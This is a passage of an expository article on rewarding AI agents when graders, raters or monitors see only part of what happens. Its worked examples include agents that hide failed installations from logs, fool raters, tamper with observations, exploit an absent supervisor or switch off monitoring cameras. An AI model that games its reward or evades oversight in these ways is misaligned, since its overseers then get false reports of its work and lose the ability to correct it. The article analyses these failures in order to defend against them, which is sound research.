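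The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. This follows from an earlier proof that it is undecidable whether a partially informed agent can meet a given cost threshold. The problem becomes NP-complete if the agent must choose one fixed action for each observation. If the agent may randomise but still has no memory, the problem is in the class PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of computer memory. Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, solve these restricted versions about 100,000 times faster than the original method, and on instances about 1,000 times larger. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise chooses sensors to maximise the agent's own expected reward.

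A grader needs different sensors from the agent. Suppose the floor at s4 is freshly painted and the designers want the agent to avoid it. An agent that starts at s3 can reach the goal through s4 and s7 or through s6 and s7. Both routes take three steps, and neither triggers the sensors on s2 and s5, the best pair for the agent. A grader with only those sensors would give both routes the same reward. A sensor on s4 would remove this blind spot.

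In the notation for measured and true totals, the grader's placement problem is to choose the set S that maximises

T(π_S), where π_S is the policy that maximises M_S(π)

Here M_S is the total reward computed from the sensors in S. Changing S changes M_S, which changes the policy whose true reward the designers care about. The Gramian scores don't include this policy, so they can't account for how it changes with S.

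### When incidents move

Another invented example shows how large the agent's response can be. A warehouse has three zones, and before anyone measures collisions, 70% of a robot's collisions happen in zone A, 20% in B and 10% in C. The designers have one sensor, which catches every collision in the zone where they place it. The robot gains G points from each collision because colliding saves time, and loses P points for each collision the sensor catches.

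If the sensor is in a given zone for a share q of the runs, and the robot can't tell where the sensor is, a collision in that zone is worth G − qP on average, where G is the reward for the time saved and P is the penalty for a detected collision. The robot can save the same time in any zone, so training pushes it towards collisions in the zone with the lowest q.

| Where the sensor is | Caught before the robot adapts | Caught after | Penalty that deters |
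|---|---|---|---|
| Always in A | 70% | 0% | None is enough |
| A, B and C in the ratio 70:20:10 | 54% | 10% | More than 10G |
| Each zone a third of the time | 33% | 33% | More than 3G |

A designer who judged these options on data from before training would choose the first, which becomes useless once the robot adapts. Equal shares are best after that, because the three shares add up to 1 and the lowest can't exceed a third. If the gains differ between zones, the sensor's share of time in each zone, q, multiplied by the penalty, P, must exceed the gain there to deter the robot. Adding these conditions together shows that P must exceed the sum of the three gains. For gains of 3, 2 and 1, the penalty must be more than 6, and the sensor should spend half its time in the first zone, a third in the second and a sixth in the third.

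The random schedule works only if the sensor moves between runs and the robot can't detect it before acting. If the designers move the sensor only after each round of retraining, the robot has time to shift its collisions to the other two zones, and each new placement just moves the gap.

After retraining, a fixed sensor in A would record no collisions. With a large enough penalty, a sensor placed in a random zone each run would eventually record none either, but only this second result would be evidence that the collisions had stopped. If the robot still caused one collision in every run, the random sensor would miss 12 in a row less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the number of collisions it records by three also gives an unbiased estimate of the total, wherever the robot goes among the three zones.

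Designers can avoid moving sensors each time the agent adapts if every route to the exploit passes through one place. For example, if a vacuum has to return to its charger, a sensor there could check its casing for new scratches from any room.

### Fixed sensors for the worst case

If the sensors can't move, a designer can instead prepare for the worst response to them. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, study placements that have to perform well on several objectives at once. The conference version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, describes this as a game in which an opponent inspects the placement and then picks the objective on which it does worst. In their water-network example, each objective F_i scores how well the sensors detect contamination that starts at a particular point. The designer solves

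max over S of minᵢ F_i(S), using at most k sensors

The minimum of the F_i may not have diminishing returns, even if every F_i does. Krause and colleagues show why this matters using an example with two objectives and four sensors. Sensor s₁ scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and s₂ does the reverse. Sensors t₁ and t₂ each add a small amount, say 0.01, to any objective not already covered by its specialist, s₁ or s₂. Greedy selection starts with t₁, because s₁ or s₂ alone leaves the minimum at zero. It then adds t₂ for a final score of 0.02, while the best pair, s₁ and s₂, scores 1.

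Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best score with exactly k sensors. Krause and colleagues' SATURATE algorithm therefore allows more than k sensors. It sets a target c and counts each objective only up to c, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. The average of these capped scores has diminishing returns again, and the greedy algorithm adds sensors until the average reaches c. SATURATE repeats this with higher or lower targets to find the highest one it can reach within the enlarged sensor limit.

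For whole-number scores, it matches the best worst-case score of k sensors if it may use up to

1 + log(the largest total score of any single sensor)

times as many. If each objective is simply whether the sensors detect a given incident, and no sensor detects more than 20 kinds, the factor is about 4. In experiments Krause and colleagues allowed no extra sensors and still got good results. On 50 years of rainfall data from 167 locations, SATURATE beat greedy selection by a wide margin and ran 5 to 10 times faster than a finely tuned search method on larger problems.

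*Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security* applies the same algorithm when an attacker may disable some of the sensors, and *Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) extends the approach to scores with only approximately diminishing returns. The guarantee covers only the incidents on the designer's list, but training may produce one that isn't on it. The guarantee also can't make up for having too few sensors. In the warehouse, any fixed placement of one or two sensors has a worst-case score of zero, while a single sensor moved at random catches a third of incidents.

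### Games with moving sensors

Security researchers have studied random schedules for this reason. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a probability for each possible patrol, and the attacker responds to those probabilities without knowing which patrol will happen that day. One application schedules airport patrols.

*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) combines sensor placement with random schedules. The simulated building has nine rooms and 14 candidate sites. Each sensor points in one of four directions and covers three cells. An intruder chooses from a list of 50 paths without knowing where the sensors point.

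With ten sensors there are over a million combinations of directions. The method avoids listing them by scoring each path by the negative logarithm of the probability that the sensors miss the intruder. Because the sensors fail independently, this score is a sum with one term per sensor, so each sensor's direction can be chosen separately. In each round, the method sets the best directions against the current mix of paths, then gives more weight to the paths where detection is least likely. The average of these choices over the rounds converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own mix. A greedy algorithm picks the sensor sites by comparing equilibrium scores. It reached 92% of the best possible score on average and found the best placement in more than half the cases.

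Only the average over rounds converges, but designers who alternate between moving a sensor and retraining the agent deploy the last policy, which is a response to the last placement. To approximate the equilibrium, they would have to train the agent against a mixture of placements.

The logarithm also makes the scores look better than the detection rates. Suppose a sensor points the right way half the time and misses the intruder with a probability of 0.8% when it does, but always misses when it points the wrong way. Averaging the logarithms of these miss probabilities corresponds to a miss rate of about 9%, but the intruder gets through about 50% of the time. A designer who wants to deter an agent needs the 50% figure, because the expected penalty depends on the actual chance of detection.

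In an *inspection game*, the inspector loses points by inspecting. Suppose the agent gains 1 point from each violation and loses 4 if it is inspected, while the inspector loses 0.5 points per inspection and saves 5 if there is a violation. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects 25% of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between violating and complying, and the agent violates 10% of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not. Doubling the agent's penalty to 8 halves inspections to 12.5% but leaves violations at 10%, since that rate depends only on the inspector's losses and savings. If the inspector can commit in advance, it can deter violations. With the penalty at 4, a training program that inspects slightly more than 25% of runs, whatever it finds, makes every violation lose the agent points on average.

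### Random audits

A random audit is an inspection with an expensive but complete measurement, such as a person watching a full recording. If a program audits a share q of the runs, chosen at random, it can pay the measured reward m on every run and add a correction of

(r − m)/q

on the audited ones, where r is the true reward. The expected reward is then m + q × (r − m)/q = r, so training gains nothing from the blind spot on average. This works wherever the agent moves its failures, as long as it can't recognise an audited run and the auditor can recover the true reward. If the agent can clean up the evidence first, the auditor has to observe the run as it happens.

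The price is noise. The correction has a standard deviation of

|r − m| × √((1 − q)/q)

If an exploit earns 1 point too much, auditing 10% of runs gives a standard deviation of 3 points, and auditing 1% gives about 10. A training algorithm needs many runs to detect a 1-point difference through that much noise. Runs that the sensors already score correctly add no noise, so a good basic set of sensors reduces the number of audits needed.

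### Evidence from agents that learn

The experiments behind these placement methods mostly don't train an agent. Smocot and colleagues drove their arm with preset pressures, Krause and colleagues used recorded rainfall, and the intruder in Bhargav and colleagues' game chose from a fixed list of paths. Bhargav and colleagues suggest taking the paths from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which would bring the game closer to the problem here. A stricter test would retrain the agent after every change in sensor placement and measure its failures with a separate sensor.

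In the arithmetic experiments with a flawed verifier, the model exploited a trigger word that always worked and ignored one that worked half the time. This is the closest evidence from a trained model, and it supports the threshold behind random audits. However, the verifier was designed to fail at random, so the model could not predict when it would fail.

The digital organisms could get past a randomised test by varying their behaviour because selection acted on single results rather than averages. Each mutant faced one test, and those that happened to pass kept all the benefit. A reinforcement learning agent that faces repeated audits incurs the average penalty, so random behaviour alone wouldn't protect it.

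## Rewards from people who see only part of what happened

Random audits work only if the auditor can determine the true reward, and people who judge an agent from video clips or logs often can't. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. People rated its behaviour from video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

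### How comparisons became a reward

OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a reward formula. The agent began by acting at random, and from time to time a person (the *rater*) watched two video clips of its behaviour and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. A program searched for the reward function that best explained the choices so far, and reinforcement learning trained the agent on that function. The program then sent the rater the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. The training used about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. A few judgements, including any mistaken ones, therefore shape a great deal of behaviour.

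To turn choices into numbers, the usual model assumes that raters pick the better run more reliably when the difference is larger. If r(x) is the total true reward of run x, a rater who sees everything prefers x to y with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[r(x) − r(y)]))

where α sets how consistent the rater is. With α = 1, a run that is better by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 points wins 95% of the time. The program can solve this for the difference:

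r(x) − r(y) = (1/α) log[P/(1 − P)]

Enough comparisons therefore determine every run's total reward, up to a constant that makes no difference to training.

The people who rated the robot hand watched clips from a camera, which records the direction of each point but not its distance. Suppose the camera is 2 metres from a ball. A hand hovering 10 cm in front of the ball, on the same line of sight, appears in the same place in the picture as a hand holding it, and only about 5% larger. The pictures differ slightly, so the two states are not strictly aliased, but few people would notice the difference. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn than grasping.

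OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The account includes no figures for how often the hand missed the object before or after this change, and no information on whether another trick appeared. The contact force between the fingers and the object, which a simulator can report, would have been a good held-out measurement. Without such a measurement, the evidence shows that the lines fixed this instance but not that the gap closed in general.

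### What the rater believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* develops a theory of such mistakes. The agent observes the full state, but the rater receives only the readings z. From these the rater forms a belief B(x | z), which gives a probability to each complete run x that might have produced them. The rater then values the readings at the average true reward under that belief:

v(z) = Σ B(x | z) r(x)

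The rater chooses between two sets of readings by the formula above, with v in place of r. The program that learns the reward makes no allowance for this and treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself. With enough comparisons, it assigns run x the measured reward

m(x) = v(h(x))

up to a constant, where h(x) is the series of readings that x produces.

Suppose a true grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and a rater who sees the hand over the ball is 80% sure it is a grasp. A successful grasp and a hover then both earn 0.8. If the robot can hover every time, but half of its attempts to grasp fail visibly, hovering earns 0.8 on average and trying to grasp earns 0.4. The true averages are 0 for hovering and 0.5 for trying to grasp.

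Lang and colleagues split the rater's error on each run into two parts:

- overestimation: E⁺(x) = max(0, m(x) − r(x))
- underestimation: E⁻(x) = max(0, r(x) − m(x))

Averaging over a policy's runs gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Their difference is the evaluation error E(π) = M(π) − T(π), the measured reward minus the true reward. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher measured reward. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true reward, typically because it gives up something valuable to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor is better informed, but there were better uses for the hour.

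Their main theorem concerns a policy π₁ that is best by measured reward but not by true reward, and a policy π₂ that is best by true reward but not by measured reward. Relative to π₂, π₁ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rearranges the definitions:

[E⁺(π₁) − E⁺(π₂)] + [E⁻(π₂) − E⁻(π₁)] = [M(π₁) − M(π₂)] + [T(π₂) − T(π₁)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. If the first is positive, people overestimate π₁ more than π₂, and π₁ has a higher measured reward, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, people underestimate π₁ less than π₂, and π₁ has a lower true reward, which is overjustification.

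The theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning the same state always produces the same reading. The algebra holds without this assumption, but the step from comparisons to m depends on it. If one run can produce several readings at random, the program receives choice frequencies averaged over those readings. The logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, so the program may learn something other than m.

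The two labels also cover more than their names suggest, and neither requires the agent to intend anything. In the grasping example, E⁺ is 0.8 for hovering and 0 for trying to grasp, while E⁻ is 0 for hovering and 0.1 for trying. Hovering therefore counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, even though it proves nothing to the rater. Its underestimation error is zero only because it achieves nothing that a rater could underestimate.

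### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and the true reward falls by a further r points because the rater dislikes hidden failures. A successful installation leaves the same message in the log with or without this instruction.

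A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations: the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let s be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then earns

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

A visible failure earns −4. Hiding errors pays as long as the silent log earns more than that, which means

s < 5/(5 + r)

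With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who sees a silent log and is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure still rewards it more than an admitted failure, because there is a 20% chance that the agent hid nothing. If the rater minds hidden failures more, so that r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

The table gives the average totals when r = 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

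| After installing the driver | True reward | Measured, s = 50% | Measured, s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, the agent learns to hide errors, which overstates its performance by 1.5 points on average. At 90%, it learns to install without hiding them, which is actually the best option.

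Lang and colleagues prove that measured and true reward agree on average if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the log and updates on it correctly. Under the policy that hides errors, every silent log means a failure, so s should be 100%, and the rater would give the policy its true 3 points. Real raters rarely know the policy that well, and training keeps changing it.

A record of the agent's commands would also remove the ambiguity. If the agent tried to install CUDA with errors hidden and the log shows no message, the install must have failed, because a successful install leaves a message. In this model, the hidden error is part of the state, so the log works as designed, unlike in cases where an agent alters the sensor itself.

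### When more suspicion doesn't help

If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. Stopping is truly worth 1 point, the honest attempt −2.5 and the hidden attempt −3.4. But a rater with s = 90% values stopping at −4.4, the honest attempt at −2.5 and the hidden attempt at about −2.9. The result is overjustification, in which the agent makes an honest attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

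Lowering s doesn't solve this. If p is the chance of success, the hidden attempt beats stopping on measured reward by

p × [10 + s(5 + r)]

which is positive whenever success is possible at all. A failed hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping, and a successful one looks much better. Whenever the chance of success is below a third, stopping is truly best, but no level of suspicion makes the agent learn to stop.

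In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation now leaves no message by default, so a log without one means that the agent either installed NumPy, for a total of 6 points, or skipped it, for a total of 1. The agent can print a long report that confirms success, but this lowers the total by r points because the rater would rather not read it. A failure is always visible and brings the total to 0.

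If the quiet installation succeeds half the time and r = 1, it has the highest true reward, averaging 3 points. But its successes look the same as skipping and its failures look worse, so skipping always gets a higher measured reward. If the rater believes that at least 30% of silent logs come from successful installations, the agent learns to skip NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, it learns to print the long report.

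Raters can't always solve such problems by changing how they choose, either. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with three actions, which can be illustrated by a robot dealing with a spill. The robot can leave the spill, cover it with a rug, or mop it up, but mopping fails one time in 20 and leaves the spill visible. Raters see only a photograph of the floor. If they favour the clean photograph, the rug scores highest because it always produces one, and if they favour the photograph of the spill, leaving it scores highest. Mopping never comes out ahead, although it may be by far the best action.

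### Building the rater's view into the learning

These failures arise partly because the program is designed as if the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues also tried a version that is given the rater's belief and searches for rewards of individual states that would explain the rater's choices under that belief. They tested both versions on the two installation tasks, with r = 1 and a simulated rater.

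| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing a silent log | Learned policy, ignoring the belief | Learned policy, using the belief | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
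| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Print long report | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Ignoring the belief failed in all four cases, and using it restored the best policy in three. Each result was the same across ten training runs. Lang and colleagues separately tested the version that ignores the belief, varying the belief and the penalty r. The CUDA agent switched policies exactly where the formula predicts, and the NumPy agent did so in all but four settings.

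The three successes are weaker evidence than they look. Lang and colleagues attribute the success on the CUDA task to luck, because their theory doesn't guarantee it. The tests were also made easier by giving the program an exact description of the rater's belief and the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, which amounts to unlimited data.

### What the feedback cannot reveal

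The failure in the first row comes from successful installations. The log contains the same message whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of the rewards for these two outcomes. If the rater considers the outcomes equally likely, rewards of 20 for success with errors hidden and 0 for success with errors logged would produce the same choices in every comparison as the true rewards, which are both 10. With a 50% chance of success, the false rewards make hiding errors worth 8 points and the honest installation worth −1.5.

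More comparisons can't rule out the false rewards, and neither can a better model of the rater. In general, the feedback reveals nothing about a change d(x) in the runs' total rewards if

Σ B(x | z) d(x) = 0 for every possible z

Lang and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the set of all such changes that can result from changing the rewards of individual states. They prove that unlimited feedback from a correctly modelled rater determines the true totals except for an unknown constant and an unknown change from this set. The program has to choose among the remaining candidates on other grounds, and in one of their examples, some candidates lead to worse policies than the program would learn by ignoring the rater's belief.

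The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though its silent log has two explanations. Three other runs have unique logs: doing nothing earns 0, failing to install NumPy without Python earns −1, and failing after installing Python earns 0. Because a run's total is the sum of its states' rewards and all runs have the same length, the program can calculate that installing Python and stopping is worth

0 + 0 − (−1) = 1

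If the rater values a silent log at 5.5, is 90% sure it means a quiet success, and values the alternative at 1, then 5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V, so a quiet success is worth V = 6. If the 90% is right, the program recovers a reward that the rater could never observe separately.

An approximate model of the rater's beliefs may be enough to infer the rewards. If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. The bound on this second error is weak, however, when a difference in reward barely affects the rater's choices, much as a small eigenvalue of the observability Gramian magnifies sensor noise. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related source of error. There, the program calculates beliefs about hidden states from an imperfect model of how those states change, then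 fits the reward to features distorted by that model.

Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many judgements based on partial views with a few based on full views, which take more effort to collect. On the CUDA task, showing raters the commands behind some successful installations would separate the two rewards that are averaged together when raters see only the log.

### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

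As Lang and colleagues acknowledge, no rater assigns a probability to every possible history of a complex environment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. In each run, every feature has a true strength and a strength the rater believes it has. The true reward is a weighted sum of the true strengths, and the rater's score is a sum of the believed strengths with the same weights. The program has to infer those weights.

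In one example, a rater scores four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The rater believes that none of the blocks has a flaw, so the scores give no information about how much weight the reward should put on flaws. Even a reward function that favours flaws would fit the scores perfectly. If the rater also scores a fifth block that seems identical to the misread one except for a flaw the rater notices, the difference between the two scores gives the weight. The program can then penalise the missed flaw too. The rater still misreads the original block, but this does no harm if the program correctly accounts for what the rater believed about it.

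The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run are weighted sums of the believed features of the runs the rater has scored. This condition is like the rank test for functional observability, with the rater's beliefs in place of the sensors. In practice, the ambiguity can disappear even if raters overlook a fault in many runs, as long as they recognise that kind of fault in some. For the robot hand, a few clips filmed from the side might have been enough if the program also had access to what the raters believed about the other clips.

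Knowledge about the reward can also help. Lang and Forré model a hand on a two-by-two grid that should press a button, with a rater who sees the grid only from below. From there, each run looks the same as its mirror image, so the feedback can't show whether the reward is for pressing in one position or in the mirrored one. With the added assumptions that only pressing can earn reward and that the scene's orientation doesn't affect the reward, the feedback determines the reward completely.

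Both examples assume that the program knows the rater's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a different model of the rater also works if it has no ambiguity of its own and can represent every combination of true rewards and feedback that the correct model can. They propose building one from a large neural network trained on broad data. The program would give the network only what the rater saw and fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activations to the rater's scores. It would then give the network the full run and apply the same weights to the new activations.

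This requires the network to make the same mistakes as the rater. When information is missing from the clip, the same network might work, because its input lacks that information too. When the rater lacks skill or attention, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and don't test it. Even if the network imitates what a person would say, its internal activations may still register the fault that the person missed.

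### Checking the full record

Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks in which an agent writes free text and uses tools. Their alternative leaves the evaluator's partial view in place and adds a second language model, the monitor, which reads the entire run and describes any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim against the record. The monitor earns the verifier's score V, and the agent earns

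m − λV

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

The verifier should give +c for a correct description of a real deception, 0 for a correct report that there is none, and −c for anything else. Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier does this perfectly, some honest policy has the highest true reward, and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's errors. An imperfect verifier must keep its average error below c/2. The best report scores at least c more than any wrong one, so errors smaller than half that gap can't reverse their order. The penalties must also outweigh the gains after allowing for the verifier's errors.

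In tests with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in a search-based question-answering task and by 39.8% in a simulated web shop. The gains persisted when the monitor was much less capable than the agent. But the method depends on a record that contains the evidence. It suits the CUDA task, where the commands reveal the trick. A monitor that received only the robot hand's video would have the same trouble judging depth as the raters.

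### Evidence from real raters

Most of this work uses simulated evaluators. Lang and Forré describe two more such experiments. In one, the evaluator could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model made an unfinished checklist appear complete by altering a file without the evaluator's knowledge. Because a programmer decides what a simulated evaluator misses, these experiments can show that agents exploit blind spots but not how often people would have them.

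The robot hand fooled real people with a limited view, but OpenAI published no error rates for them. Lang and Forré also cite Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which language models led people to overrate the models' answers and programs. Those people lacked time or expertise, which is a different problem from a missing camera angle, because a fuller record would have given them more to check in the same amount of time.

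## Agents that can block or switch off the measurement

The robot hand that hovered in front of an object exploited the camera's position, but some agents can also change what a camera records. For example, a cleaning robot could cover the lens with a cloth, push the mess out of view, or hold up a photograph of a clean floor.

The definitions already cover a robot that blocks the camera, because the state includes the camera's condition. The state is s = (w, c), where w is the room and c is the camera's condition. When the lens is clear, h(w, c) is a picture of the room. If the robot covers the lens, h(w, c) is a black image whatever the room looks like, so every possible room is aliased with every other, and the blind spot grows from one corner to the whole room.

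A black image shows that a reading is missing, and designers can decide in advance what reward to give for it. But if the agent pushes mess out of the camera's range or shows the camera a photograph of a clean floor, the reading is the same as for a clean room, so a rule for missing readings doesn't apply.

### Two gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents test environments in which an agent moves around a board of at most ten by ten squares. The agent trains on a visible reward, which corresponds to the measured reward. A hidden performance function, which corresponds to the true reward, scores how well the agent does what the designers want.

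In one environment, an agent is supposed to water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) classes this as tampering with observations. Suppose there are ten plants, and the agent earns 1 point per step for each one that looks watered. If the agent can keep eight plants watered, using the bucket instead raises its measured reward from 8 to 10 points per step while the plants dry out.

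In the absent-supervisor environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden square, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can always tell which ones. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that taking the shortcut unsupervised yields a visible reward of 47 points but a true reward of 17. Leike and colleagues compare taking the shortcut only when unsupervised to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

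The agent can exploit the supervisor's absence only because it knows when the supervisor is absent. If it didn't, the shortcut would earn 47 − 0.5 × 30 = 32 points on average, and any detour of fewer than 15 extra steps would earn more. But if the agent could send the supervisor away by giving up 1 point, it would do so whenever the detour took more than one extra step, and hiding whether the supervisor is present would no longer help.

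Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden performance functions wherever those differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to account for an unseen objective.

### What a missing reading earns

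Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step in which its camera sees a mess and 0.1 points for each step in which the camera is off. If a mess is present with probability p, the robot loses an average of p points per step with the camera on. If missing readings count as zero, it loses only 0.1 points per step with the camera off, so it scores higher by switching the camera off whenever p is above 0.1.

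Now suppose the robot can prevent all mess by cleaning, which lowers its reward by 0.3 points per step, and there is always a mess if it doesn't clean. The table compares three ways of filling in the missing reading: zero, the worst possible value (−1), and an accurate estimate of what the camera would have recorded.

| Behaviour | True reward | Filled with zero | Filled with −1 | Filled with estimate |
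|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on, clean | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Camera on, leave mess | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Camera off, clean | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Camera off, leave mess | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

If missing camera readings are filled in with zeros, the robot learns to switch off the camera and leave the mess. Raising the penalty for a visible mess to 10 points doesn't change this, because the robot can avoid that penalty either by cleaning, which loses 0.3 points, or by switching off the camera, which loses 0.1. The designers would have to raise the penalty for switching off the camera above 0.3 points, or change the value used for missing readings.

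Filling in 0 for a missing reading gives the agent a reason to block the measurement only if it expects a reward below 0 when seen. Filling in −1 instead removes that incentive. So does adding 1 to the reward for every visible step, because a visibly clean step is then worth 1 and a visible mess is worth 0, the same as a missing reading.

The pessimistic value penalizes the robot even when readings go missing by accident. If the camera in one room breaks, the robot loses 1 point per step there whatever it does, so it has no reason to clean the room and is better off avoiding it.

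An accurate estimate avoids both problems, but the average of past readings isn't accurate enough. Suppose the robot makes a mess on 30% of its steps and learns to switch off the camera just before each one. All the steps on camera are then clean, so the average penalty falls to zero and the robot again loses only 0.1 in reward for hiding a mess. The estimate has to depend on what the robot did while the camera was off, so the grader needs another source of that information, such as a log of the robot's actions.

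### Monitored decision processes

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, turned this problem into a general model. It has two parts: an environment, which generates a reward r_E at every step, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent receives that reward or a blank. The monitor has its own state, such as on or off, and its own reward r_M, which may be a charge for being monitored. The agent can influence both parts, and its objective is the expected total, with later rewards discounted, of

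r_E + r_M

including every r_E that the monitor hid. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill counts against it as much as if the owner had been there.

This defines the right objective but doesn't give the training algorithm the hidden rewards. In one example, an agent moves back and forth between neighbouring places. One round trip earns −10 and +2, and the other earns −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see the reward for any move without penalty. If unseen rewards count as zero, the agent can ask only on the move worth +2, so the round trip that loses 8 points appears to gain 2.

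Parisi and colleagues then compared five ways of handling blanks on a three-by-three grid, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.2 points for each monitored step. A harder version added squares where the agent lost 10 points. In the hardest version, the agent turned the monitor on and off by walking to a button instead of just asking. The table shows which of the five methods led to the best policy.

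| Treatment of a blank | Basic grid | Penalty squares | Penalty squares and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | No | No | No |
| Skip the update | No | No | No |
| Learn two values and add them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learn two values, put the task first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate the missing reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that counted missing rewards as zero walked across the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to reach the goal. The agent that skipped the update when a reward was missing learned values only for monitored moves, so it kept asking to be monitored, and on the button grid it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

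Learning separate values for the task and for the monitoring penalty works until the two conflict. On the button grid, the task values favoured the safe path to the goal, while the monitoring values favoured the quickest way to end the episode and stop the penalties. In one corner, their sum favoured neither, and the agent walked into the wall. Putting the task first avoided this, but the agent then never made the detour to turn the monitor off.

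The successful method keeps a running average of the observed rewards for each environment state and action, and uses it to replace blanks. The average ignores the state of the monitor, so a penalty that the agent received while monitored also counts when nobody is watching. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy under these conditions:

- the environment and monitor have finitely many states and actions, and the agent can keep returning to all of them
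- the agent can observe the reward for every environment state and action under some condition of the monitor
- the monitor is truthful, meaning that it passes on the true reward or a blank, never a false number

The model also assumes that the agent always observes the environment's state, even when it can't observe the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that can sense when it spills water. It fails if the robot covers the only camera that could record the spill, because the learning program then has no state to look up in its table of averages.

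### Exploring when rewards are hidden

The convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying everything, which ordinary exploration methods may not achieve. Many of them are *optimistic*, meaning that they treat untried actions as excellent until observed rewards show otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this can fail in a corridor with a small coin nearby at one end and a large coin far away at the other. The agent always receives the reward for a coin it collects, but it can observe that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't observe the reward, it learns nothing and does the same thing next time.

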